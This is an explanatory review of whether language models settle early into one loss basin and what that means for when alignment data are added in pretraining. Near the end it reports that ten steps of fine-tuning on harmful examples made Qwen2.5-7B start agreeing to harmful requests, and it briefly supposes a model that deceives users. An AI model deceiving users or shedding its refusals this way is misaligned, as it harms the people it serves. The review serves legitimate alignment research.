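# Early basin commitment and the timing of alignment interventions in language model pretraining

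## What is early basin commitment, and why would it matter for alignment data?

Early basin commitment is when a neural network settles, early in training, into one region of low error, called a basin. Two copies of a network made at the start of training can reach quite different solutions because of chance events such as the order of the examples. Copies made after a certain point end in the same basin whatever the order. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in image classifiers.

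Whether large language models commit to a basin early matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers increasingly try to shape a model's conduct through its training text, by removing harmful documents, labelling them, or adding examples of good behaviour. If a model enters its basin early and the basin fixes its conduct, developers have to include that text early in training. Otherwise, they can add it near the end and revise it without retraining the whole model.

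### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights step by step so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

Language models are trained in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, documents these stages unusually well for its largest model, which has about 379 billion weights. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen material, such as long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. During the first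 and largest part of midtraining, the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell to a tenth of its peak. Post-training then turned this base model into an assistant and agent. The team used reinforcement learning, which favours behaviour that scores well, to train five specialist versions, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

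Midtraining thus took about 11% of the tokens before post-training. Developers draw its boundaries differently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

### Loss, basins and the straight-line test

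Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in the K2 vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. A model with a loss of 2.50 gives the actual next token a probability of about 8% (as a geometric average).

For a fixed body of text, the loss depends only on the weights. We can picture each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and the loss as the height of the ground at that point. Training moves the weights downhill, but each step uses only a small batch of examples, so the path depends on the order of the data. In image training, random alterations of the pictures add to the variation. All such randomness that differs between runs of the same recipe is called training noise.

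A basin is, roughly, a valley in this landscape. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) define it more strictly. Points on the straight line between two points in a basin should mostly lie in the basin too, with about the same loss, and the loss should rise just outside it. They require straight lines because earlier work had found curved paths of low loss between almost any two trained networks. If curved paths counted, nearly every solution would lie in the same basin, and the term would not help distinguish between them.

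The test for two trained networks A and B follows from this. Blend their weights number by number, taking a share α from A and the remaining 1 − α from B, and measure the loss L of each blend. The loss barrier is the largest rise above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

barrier(A, B) = max over α in (0, 1) of [ L(αA + (1−α)B) − αL(A) − (1−α)L(B) ]

The two subtracted terms together are the weighted average of the endpoint networks' losses. Subtracting them means that a steady rise in loss from a better network to a worse one does not count as a barrier.

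Suppose A has a loss of 2.50 and B a loss of 2.52. Halfway between them, α is ½ and the weighted average of their losses is 2.51. If the half-and-half blend also has a loss of 2.51, the rise there is zero. The barrier is also zero if no other blend has a larger rise. If the half-and-half blend instead has a loss of 4.80, the rise is 4.80 − 2.51 = 2.29. That blend is much worse than either A or B and gives the right token a probability below 1%.

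Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error instead of the loss used in the formula above. They tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the two networks and counted any rise in error of less than two percentage points as zero.

A barrier between two networks shows that they are in different basins in the straight-line sense, but Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that inferring a shared basin from the absence of a barrier takes extra assumptions. A barrier also need not mean that two networks behave differently. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the network to another point in weight space without changing what it computes. A blend of the original and the reordered copy mixes unrelated neurons and can perform badly. This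 is why, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, researchers usually find linear mode connectivity either when the networks share the early part of their training or when someone has first rearranged the neurons of one to match the other.

To study the effect of shared early training, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, trained both to the end with different training noise, and measured the barrier between the results. They repeated this for larger values of k. Basin commitment is the point after which the barrier stays at about zero. Every network reaches this point by the last step, because the copies then have no training left in which to diverge, so the substantive claim is that it happens early. It did in image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is thinner.

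### What developers can change in the data

Data filtering removes unwanted documents or tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which an automatic scorer rates every document, and the developer discards those below a threshold and repeats the rest to fill the same token budget.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes rephrasing a harmful passage so that it keeps its useful facts but explains why acting on those facts would be dangerous.

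Conditional training keeps bad text in the training data and labels it. Korbak and colleagues put a control token before each sentence or line of code, using one token for good text and another for bad. The model learns to write both kinds, and the developer then prompts it with the "good" token when it is used. A related method inserts a warning tag throughout harmful documents. During generation, software discards any continuation that looks likely to lead to the tag.

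Upsampling adds or repeats a desired kind of document. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well for about 1% of the training data. They aimed to shift the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when prompted to act as an AI assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses the term "alignment midtraining" for training on such documents after pretraining and usually before any fine-tuning.

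A curriculum is a deliberate order of the data, and any of these methods can become part of one. Its main settings are the onset (when in pretraining the intervention begins) and the dose (the total number of tokens of intervention data the model sees). The two are easy to confuse in an experiment, because an intervention that starts earlier and runs at the same rate also delivers a larger dose. What counts as late also varies between studies. Sam and colleagues' latest onset comes after 60% of the pretraining tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues intervened only in the last 9% of base-model training in one set of runs and the last 1% in another.

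### The argument in three steps

The case for putting alignment data early, so far as it rests on basins, goes like this:

1. Language models commit to a basin early in pretraining.
2. The basin fixes the behaviour that matters for alignment.
3. Therefore alignment data that arrive late can only refine what is already there.

The first step extends a finding about image classifiers to much larger networks with a different task. One reason to doubt it is that the largest language models may end training very far from convergence, the state in which more training would change little. Robert Kirk argues that they do in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, and infers that random differences in later fine-tuning probably still affect how they behave. He labels these inferences speculative, and they are drawn from smaller models.

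The second step comes from work on text classifiers. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned copies of one language model, varying only the random seed. The resulting networks fell into separate basins. Networks in one basin relied on sentence structure, while those in the other relied on which words two sentences had in common. Runs that were well inside a basin stayed there as training continued.

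That is suggestive, but those classifiers did one narrow task, and the barrier measured performance on it. A general language model's loss is averaged over many kinds of text. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from text about how an AI assistant behaves. Even if blending two networks raised the loss on those tokens by a full unit, the overall loss would rise by only 0.001, and the barrier would still look like zero. Two models could therefore share a basin by the usual test even if only one of them deceives users.

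The third step has a gap even if the first two hold. Basin commitment means that reshuffling the *same* data no longer matters, but a late alignment intervention introduces different data. Kwok and colleagues found that networks which had become stable to training noise still diverged when the researchers disturbed their weights more strongly. A network can also learn something new while staying in its basin. Neyshabur and colleagues took copies of a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them to read chest X-rays, and the copies ended in the same basin. Refining a network within a basin may therefore change it a good deal.

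### Two readings and their predictions

On the early-commitment reading, alignment-relevant behaviour is largely fixed early, and late data only refine it. Korbak and colleagues argued in this spirit in 2023 that developers should bring in human preferences from the start, since a model that has learned undesirable behaviour must later unlearn it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues make the strongest recent case in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They worry that values added after pretraining become a "thin overlay", so they place short first-person reflections on right and wrong in the training text from the first token. Their reasons are that early information can have lasting effects and that pretraining covers far more kinds of situation than post-training does. Since neither reason depends on basins, the early-commitment reading could be right even if the basin argument fails.

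Early basin commitment predicts that, at a fixed dose, an intervention does less the later it starts. Late data should have shallow effects. The model should do well on questions close to the added documents but less well on unfamiliar dilemmas, and the gains should tend to wear off under further fine-tuning. If basins are the cause, the effect should also fall most steeply for interventions that start around the point of basin commitment. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger add a sharper prediction in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on how far the details of training determine what a model becomes. If models fall early into stable clusters, a late push should either fade almost completely or, if it is strong enough, move the model permanently into another cluster, so partial, lasting shifts should be rare.

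On the late-shaping reading, this behaviour stays open to change late in pretraining, whatever the basin. Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment documents remain effective when developers add them late, though they also allow that early tendencies may be hard to overwrite. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) go further for one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. They report that the last text before fine-tuning affects how much of that refusal survives later training. If the late-shaping reading is right, a modest dose of alignment data near the end should move behaviour about as much as the same dose spread throughout, or more, with no abrupt change at the point of commitment. Two copies of a model with no barrier between them could have quite different alignment priors. However, a model that is still open to change can also be reshaped by whatever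 comes after the alignment data.

Sam and colleagues worry that safety data introduced too late may have effects that are superficial and easy to remove, while data introduced too early may constrain a model before it has learned the basic structure of language.

Better results from adding alignment data early would not be enough to establish the basin argument. The early group may have been trained on more alignment data, or seen it in more varied contexts. Minder and colleagues addressed the first problem by training their early and late models on exactly the same set of tokens. Testing the basin explanation itself would require forking one run at many points, adding the alignment data at each, and measuring both the barrier and the behaviour of the resulting models.

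Each reading may also be right about different behaviors. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, training had to include reflections from the first token to change how a model ranks its values, but including them only in midtraining was enough to make it resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

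## When does training settle into one basin, and is this known for large language models?

In the best-known experiment, image classifiers settled into one basin between 1.5% and 20% of the way through training. Nobody knows the corresponding point for large language models. No published study appears to have forked the pretraining of a decoder language model (the kind that predicts the next token) at many points and measured the loss barrier between the finished copies. The closest experiments suggest that such models have settled into one basin by the end of pretraining, but they do not show when.

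### The fork experiment in image classifiers

Frankle and colleagues devised their fork experiment while studying pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights. Only some pruned networks could still train to full accuracy, and the sparsest did so only when their outcome no longer depended on training noise.

In the same test on five unpruned networks, the two copies of each network shared only their random starting weights when they separated at step 0. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, was already stable at that point, since blending its copies raised the error by less than one percentage point. For the other four networks, each copy was accurate on its own, but blends of the two did no better than random guessing.

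As the copies separated later, the barrier shrank. It fell below the threshold of two percentage points of test error at these points:

| Network | Training images | Copies stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger pictures, 1,000 classes) | epoch 28 | 16% |
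| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images.

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which alone might shrink the barrier between them. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full length of a normal run after the fork, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones. However, the control covered only ResNet-20 and VGG-16, not the two ImageNet networks, which committed latest.

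The ImageNet figures also depend on whether stability is measured by test error or training error. Using training error, ResNet-50 became stable later than 20% of the way through training, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point tested. The choice made no difference for the three smaller networks.

### Commitment as a matter of degree

Kwok and colleagues removed all training noise, so two copies of a network saw the same data in the same order and differed only by a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen step. At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to send two copies of ResNet-20 into separate basins. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the network's initial random weights, produced a barrier.

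Stability thus kept growing throughout training. The 3% that Frankle and colleagues report for ResNet-20 is the point at which ordinary training noise became too weak to separate the copies. With a stronger disturbance, that point would come later.

The direction of the disturbance also matters. Near the start, almost any change to the weights separated the copies, but later some directions did so more easily than others. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn that results from training noise may not carry over to other disturbances. This warning applies to alignment documents because they push the weights in a fairly consistent direction for many steps, whereas the effects of a reshuffled data order partly cancel out.

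The training recipe also affects when a network commits to a basin. A longer warm-up (the gradual rise of the learning rate at the start), larger batches, and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, made it less stable. Language model developers commonly combine warm-up and large batches with a version of Adam and weight decay. Because these choices have opposing effects, we can't tell from the recipe alone whether language models should commit earlier or later than image classifiers.

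The same study also tested language models, but it disturbed them during fine-tuning. It took checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps of MultiBERT, a set of retrained copies of the text model BERT, and fine-tuned each on several language tasks. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. Similarly, longer pretraining sometimes made OLMo, a decoder model with billions of weights, less stable when its checkpoints were fine-tuned on mathematical word problems.

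Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its pretraining text that it becomes brittle. Whatever the cause, commitment to a basin seems to hold only for a given task and training procedure. Training runs that start from the same model might all stay in one basin when trained on more of the same pretraining text, but end up in different basins when the data change.

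### Confinement inside a basin

Training may not move freely along the line between two networks, even when the loss is flat along it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) describes a second kind of barrier, which comes from how steeply the loss rises on either side of the line.

Picture a valley with a level floor, narrow in some places and wide in others. Training noise keeps knocking the weights up the sides. Where the sides are steep, each knock tends to push them back towards the wider parts of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues capture this in a model with two coordinates, x across the valley and y along it:

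loss = ½ · g(y) · x²

Here g(y) is the steepness of the sides at position y. On the valley floor x is zero, so the loss is zero for every y and there is no loss barrier. But noise keeps x fluctuating, and averaged over those fluctuations, the weights behave as if the loss had an extra term proportional to T · ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. They therefore drift towards places where g is small. T grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

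The effect also appeared in real image networks. When a network was started partway along a low-loss path between two trained solutions and trained while kept on that path, it drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it drift faster, as the model predicts.

They also repeated the fork experiment on ResNet-20. The loss barrier between the copies fell quickly as the fork was moved later in training, but the bump in steepness between them persisted for later forks. A larger network trained on a harder set of images showed the same pattern. Two copies can therefore have a low loss barrier between them, the usual test for sharing a basin, and still occupy separate parts of the basin that training is very unlikely to move between. On this account, the loss barrier shows when a network enters a broad region, and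 the network settles into a particular part of that region later.

Nobody seems to have looked for such steepness barriers between copies of a language model, though there is evidence that noise shapes the landscape late in pretraining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights and measured how steeply the loss rose around them. Early in training, the models moved from steep regions to flatter ones. After that, smaller batches led to wider basins and larger batches led to deeper ones.

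The early movement towards flatter regions of the loss landscape is the opposite of what several earlier studies found in small networks, where training typically moves towards steeper regions. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that language models settle into a basin on the same schedule as image classifiers. However, the measurements follow individual runs, so they cannot show when two copies of a model would stop separating.

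### Could the separate basins be the same network in disguise?

The neurons in a layer of 128 can be reordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways without changing the network's behaviour. If two runs ended in separate basins only because their neurons were in a different order, early commitment would just select one of many networks that behave identically, so it would have no consequences for alignment.

Reordering neurons sometimes removes the barrier. *BUMP* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Ainsworth and colleagues, who reordered the neurons of one network to match another trained independently, and then found no barrier between the two. Kwok and colleagues applied the same matching method to their separated copies of ResNet-20, but the barriers did not fall. Copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal activity. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably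 learned different functions, though they allow that a better matching method might still find an ordering that removes the barrier.

That possibility deserves more weight in transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a transformer's weights can be changed in many more ways than reordering without affecting its behaviour. For example, a transformer calculates attention scores, which set how much one token influences another, by multiplying two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by a suitable matrix and making the opposite change to the key weights moves the model to another point in weight space but leaves every attention score the same.

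Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used these extra freedoms to align pairs of independently trained models. They adjusted the behaviour-preserving changes step by step to reduce the loss of the blends. For Pythia, a family of openly released decoder models, the loss barriers on Wikipedia text were as follows:

| Model size (weights) | No alignment | Matching by similarity of weights | Changes learned for both models |
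|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Matching by similarity, an extension of the method Kwok and colleagues used, barely lowered the barrier and in two cases raised it. The learned changes removed more than 90% of the barrier at every size. A high barrier that remains after simple matching is therefore weak evidence that two transformers differ. This doubt applies less to the ResNet result. Simple matching usually lowers barriers at least somewhat between image networks that started from different weights, but it did nothing for copies that started from the same weights.

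The barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen call near zero, is not negligible for a language model. It corresponds to a rise of about 20% in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), increasing an ordinary model from 125 million to 350 million weights improved perplexity by about the same amount, on different text. Among larger models, the barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was considerably higher for OLMo at 7 billion.

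Given these results, perhaps nearly all runs of a recipe end in the same basin once one allows for symmetry. The first step of the argument could then be true but matter little, because early commitment would only select among near-equivalent versions of one solution. Runs could still differ in real ways, however, because some barriers remain.

### What researchers have measured in language models

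*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public comparison of repeated pretraining runs, covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run took 143,000 steps on a collection of about 300 billion tokens. Learning followed similar phases whatever the random seed, with changes near steps 1,000 and 10,000, or about 0.7% and 7% of training.

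The runs nevertheless gave different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice tests with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two science tests, agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. A run's agreement with its own final answers was also about 0.5 at step 10,000 and rose through the rest of training. Many answers were therefore still changing after the broad phases had passed.

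These runs do not show when training settles into one basin, because they differed in both their starting weights and their data. A fork experiment is meant to measure the effect of shared early training, which these runs did not have.

Other work finds that the relative sizes of a weight matrix's singular values settle early within a single training run. Singular values are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked their relative sizes in GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 2 billion weights. In the smallest model, with 124 million weights, the relative sizes nearly stopped changing around step 1,000, just as the loss went from falling quickly to falling slowly.

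This may not be the moment of commitment, because two copies could share these singular values and still end in separate basins. Matrices with identical singular values can stretch their inputs in entirely different directions. The weights also kept moving long after step 1,000, but that isn't evidence against commitment, since a network's weights can move far without changing its outputs much. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, found large regions where this is possible around small networks that classify handwritten digits. In one example, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in directions that have little effect on the outputs as in ordinary ones.

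The word "basin" can also mislead here, because *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* uses it for the region around one trained model in which random changes to the weights hardly affect performance. Larger models have larger regions of this kind. The size of the region measures robustness to those changes, but doesn't show whether two copies of a run would end in the same region.

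Averaging experiments come closer to the fork test. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) improved performance by averaging checkpoints from the stable phase of pretraining. This suggests that the checkpoints lay in a common low-loss region, but they all came from the same training run.

*Branch-Train-Merge* did separate the paths. It trained a decoder model on mixed text for a shared "seed" phase, made eight copies, trained each on a different kind of text, and averaged their weights. Without a seed phase, the copies shared only their random starting weights, and the averaged model was useless, with a perplexity in the thousands, compared with about 16 to 25 for ordinary models of the same sizes. With a long enough seed phase, averaging worked. On kinds of text that the copies had not trained on, the averaged model did best when the seed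 phase took up about 60% of all training steps for the smallest size (125 million weights) and about 40% for the next size up (350 million).

This is the closest thing to a fork experiment across language model pretraining, and it agrees with the image results that sharing starting weights is not enough but sharing early training is. The 40% and 60% figures are not commitment times. The copies trained on different kinds of text, which should separate them more than reshuffling the data would, so commitment against training noise may well come earlier. The total amount of training was also fixed, so a longer seed phase left the copies less time to separate. Frankle and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their small image networks, but *Branch-Train-Merge* has no matching control. It also reports the quality of the averaged model, not the barrier between two copies.

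In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied the other end of pretraining. They ran several branches of midtraining from one pretrained language model, and the branches differed in settings such as data order, learning rate, batch size or optimizer. For two of the branches, they averaged checkpoints within each branch and then blended the two averages. The best blends had a lower loss on held-out text than either average alone.

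By the end of pretraining, then, this model seems to have been committed to one basin under changes of that kind. The test somewhat favoured that outcome, because the researchers dropped any branch whose training loss strayed more than 1% from the baseline. More importantly for alignment, all branches trained on the same data mixture. Adding alignment documents in midtraining would change the mixture, and Huang and colleagues leave such changes for future work.

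The missing experiment would be feasible at small scale. If researchers forked one run after 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 50% of pretraining, with the original run serving as one copy in each pair, the five extra copies would need 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 4.16 full runs of additional training. For comparison, Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine additional runs at every model size. A useful version would measure the barrier separately on different kinds of text, including text about AI assistants.

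### What 3% and 20% would mean in tokens

A language model trained on 600 billion tokens would commit to a basin after 18 billion tokens if it did so at the same share of training as ResNet-20 (3%), or after 120 billion at the same share as ResNet-50 (20%).

These numbers show what is at stake, but they are not estimates. They assume that the share of training is the right unit, and nothing in the experiments establishes that. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps of 128 pictures each, which is about five passes through its training set. Three ways of carrying that over to the language model give very different answers:

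- If the share of training matters, the model commits after 18 billion tokens.
- If the number of steps matters, it commits after about 4 billion, assuming batches of about 2 million tokens as in *PolyPythias*.
- If the number of passes through the data matters, it would need about 3 trillion tokens, so a model that sees its 600 billion tokens once never gets there.

Network size does not predict the timing any better. VGG-16 has more than 50 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and committed to a basin earlier, while the networks trained on ImageNet committed later than both. Four image classifiers are too few to separate the effects of size, data and training recipe.

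Uncertainty about when commitment happens matters little for some alignment interventions. In one set of runs, Tice and colleagues intervened during the final 9% of training. In a 600-billion-token run, that stage would begin after 546 billion tokens, well past both the 18-billion and 120-billion marks. The uncertainty matters more for an intervention that begins at 20%, which could come before or after commitment.

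## Does settling into a basin fix how a model behaves?

Settling into a basin probably does not fix how a model behaves in general. In some small classifiers, the basin is associated with behaviour, but networks that share a basin can behave differently, and new data can change a network's behaviour without moving it out of its basin. The second step of the argument therefore holds only for traits with special properties, and there is little evidence that alignment-relevant traits have them.

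### Basins and rules in text classifiers

Juneja and colleagues give the best evidence for the second step. Their fine-tuned copies of BERT differed in the order of the examples and, on two of the three tasks, in the starting weights of the output layer. There were 100 copies for each of the first two tasks and 48 for the third. Each task had an ordinary test and a diagnostic set, made to show which rule a network had learned:

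- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its diagnostic set, HANS, contains pairs that defeat common shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog" share all their words, but the second does not follow from the first.
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, reorders the words of questions in ways that can change the meaning.
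- CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. Its diagnostic set takes sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not cover.

To sort the copies into basins, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter version of the loss barrier, called the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier between any two points P and Q on the line from A to B:

gap(A, B) = max over P, Q on the line AB of barrier(P, Q)

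This also catches a bump in the middle of a dip, where the loss never rises above the average of the two ends. They measured the gap on ordinary examples only, so the diagnostic sets played no part in forming the clusters. The clusters scored as follows (higher is better, and 1 is perfect for F1 and correlation):

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
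| MNLI | HANS, shared words (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | New sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the clusters did almost equally well on the ordinary test but differed threefold on HANS. Even the larger cluster scored below the 50% that guessing would give on HANS, so it was usually misled by the shared words. It also did worse than the other cluster on pairs in which the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first but need not be true. Each basin was therefore associated with a different shortcut.

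The other tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the ordinary test separated the clusters more cleanly than the diagnostic set did, so the clusters may partly reflect the networks' overall quality. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one network.

### Where the pattern reappears and where it fails

The clusters depended on the model and how it was trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size between them but formed no clear clusters. In BERT, training the output layer before the rest of the network largely removed the clusters.

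Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found no split when they fine-tuned copies of another text model, T5, on MNLI with different data orders. However, they repeated each comparison only three times. If 12 networks in 100 belong to the smaller cluster, as Juneja and colleagues found for BERT, only about 21% of random pairs include one network from each cluster, so with three pairs, they would miss the split about half the time.

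Small language models trained from scratch can also learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether they turn statements into questions by following sentence structure or linear word order. Across random seeds, models tended to score either near 0% or near 100% on sentences where the two rules disagree. Training data mix and model size both affected this pattern.

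Such a split need not come from basins in the training loss. In similar experiments, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some runs kept switching between the two rules while their training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. No rise in training loss kept these runs on one rule, though one may have done so in the other runs.

The closest evidence for the second step comes from image classifiers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a false cue to training pictures, a small box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned ones stopped relying on the box. With a low or medium rate, there was usually no barrier, and the networks kept relying on the box.

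In one case, 80% of the original pictures contained a box. After fine-tuning at the low rate, accuracy was about 70% on pictures without boxes but 16% on pictures with boxes in random positions. When the researchers swapped the picture and left the box in place, the network still chose the class the box indicated 91% of the time.

The clean pictures contained no boxes, so fine-tuning never penalised the network for following a box. Early habits would survive late alignment data that worked the same way. But alignment documents usually show an AI system acting well in situations where it might act badly, so training on them directly discourages the bad behaviour. Lubana and colleagues did remove the reliance on boxes with a method that pushed the network out of its basin. However, the method also trained the network to respond alike to pictures with and without boxes, so the result does not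 show that leaving the basin was necessary.

### Stability to noise and stability to new data

Even where basins and behaviour are correlated, the fork experiments cover only reshuffled data. The effects of reshuffling partly cancel out, whereas the effects of new documents tend to add up.

Suppose each training step moves a weight by one unit and nothing pulls it back. After 10,000 steps in random directions, the weight will typically be about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from where it started, compared with 10,000 units if every step went in the same direction. A network can therefore be stable when its training data is reshuffled and still be moved far by a weak but steady push.

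In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) separated the effect of the training data from that of training noise. They started two copies of a network from the same weights, kept the training noise the same, and trained each copy on a different half of the images. With small batches, barriers appeared between the copies for all but the shallowest networks. Larger batches and lower learning rates partly reduced these barriers.

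Different data can therefore separate two copies of a network even without noise. But these copies split at the very start of training, when reshuffling the data is enough to separate most image networks. The experiment does not show how new data affect a network that has already settled into a basin.

### Different behaviour inside one basin

New data could change a committed network by moving it to another basin or within its current one. The second possibility matters more here because there would be no loss barrier by which to detect the change.

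Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry removes, they must use different mechanisms. The second step depends on the converse, that networks without such a barrier must use the same mechanism. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports the conjecture in this converse form. But Lubana and colleagues expressly allow that networks without a barrier may use different mechanisms, although they regard the known exceptions as mostly theoretical.

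In practice, fine-tuned language models can share a basin and still differ in their skills. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of T5 on MNLI and another on ANLI, a different set of inference problems. No blend on the straight line between the two copies' weights performed worse than both copies. But each copy was better at its own problems, and the blends gradually lost one skill as they gained the other.

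The same holds, more loosely, after further pretraining. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. They then fine-tuned the original and each descendant to classify how chemicals and proteins interact. Blends of the original and a descendant did nearly as well as either model alone, but blends with an independently pretrained RoBERTa did much worse.

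The descendants had changed, however. Task-specific weights made for the original worked less well when the researchers used them in the first descendant, and most of this drop in performance came early in its new pretraining. Since the two models' attention patterns still looked alike, this is evidence of moderate change. Fine-tuning both models on the same task may also have made them more similar before the test.

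Toxicity is more closely related to alignment. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within half a point of the original. A random change to the weights had little effect on either measure. These figures cover only the original and edited models, not the points between them in weight space, so they suggest but don't prove that the two models share a basin.

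On the larger Llama-2-7B, however, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that the plain edit could not cut toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The edit worked once the researchers removed the part of the change that toxic fine-tuning shared with unrelated fine-tuning.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained versions of Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights to specialise in mathematics, code, following instructions, other languages or safety. The average barrier between specialists stayed below 0.35, even after five times the optimal amount of training. A barrier near 0.35 could still mean a rise of about 40% in perplexity, so the most heavily trained specialists may share a basin only loosely. The researchers attribute the low barrier to their training method, which restricts each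 specialist to a small set of possible weight changes.

Refusal rates varied widely among models built from these specialists. At the largest size, plain averages of the five refused at most 25.5% of harmful test requests, while the refusal rate reached 68.5% when the five were combined another way.

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while keeping other abilities. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for only ten steps. The model soon began its answers by agreeing to harmful requests, but its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

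### A toy case with one steep and one flat direction

Imagine a model with just two weights, a and b, and this pretraining loss:

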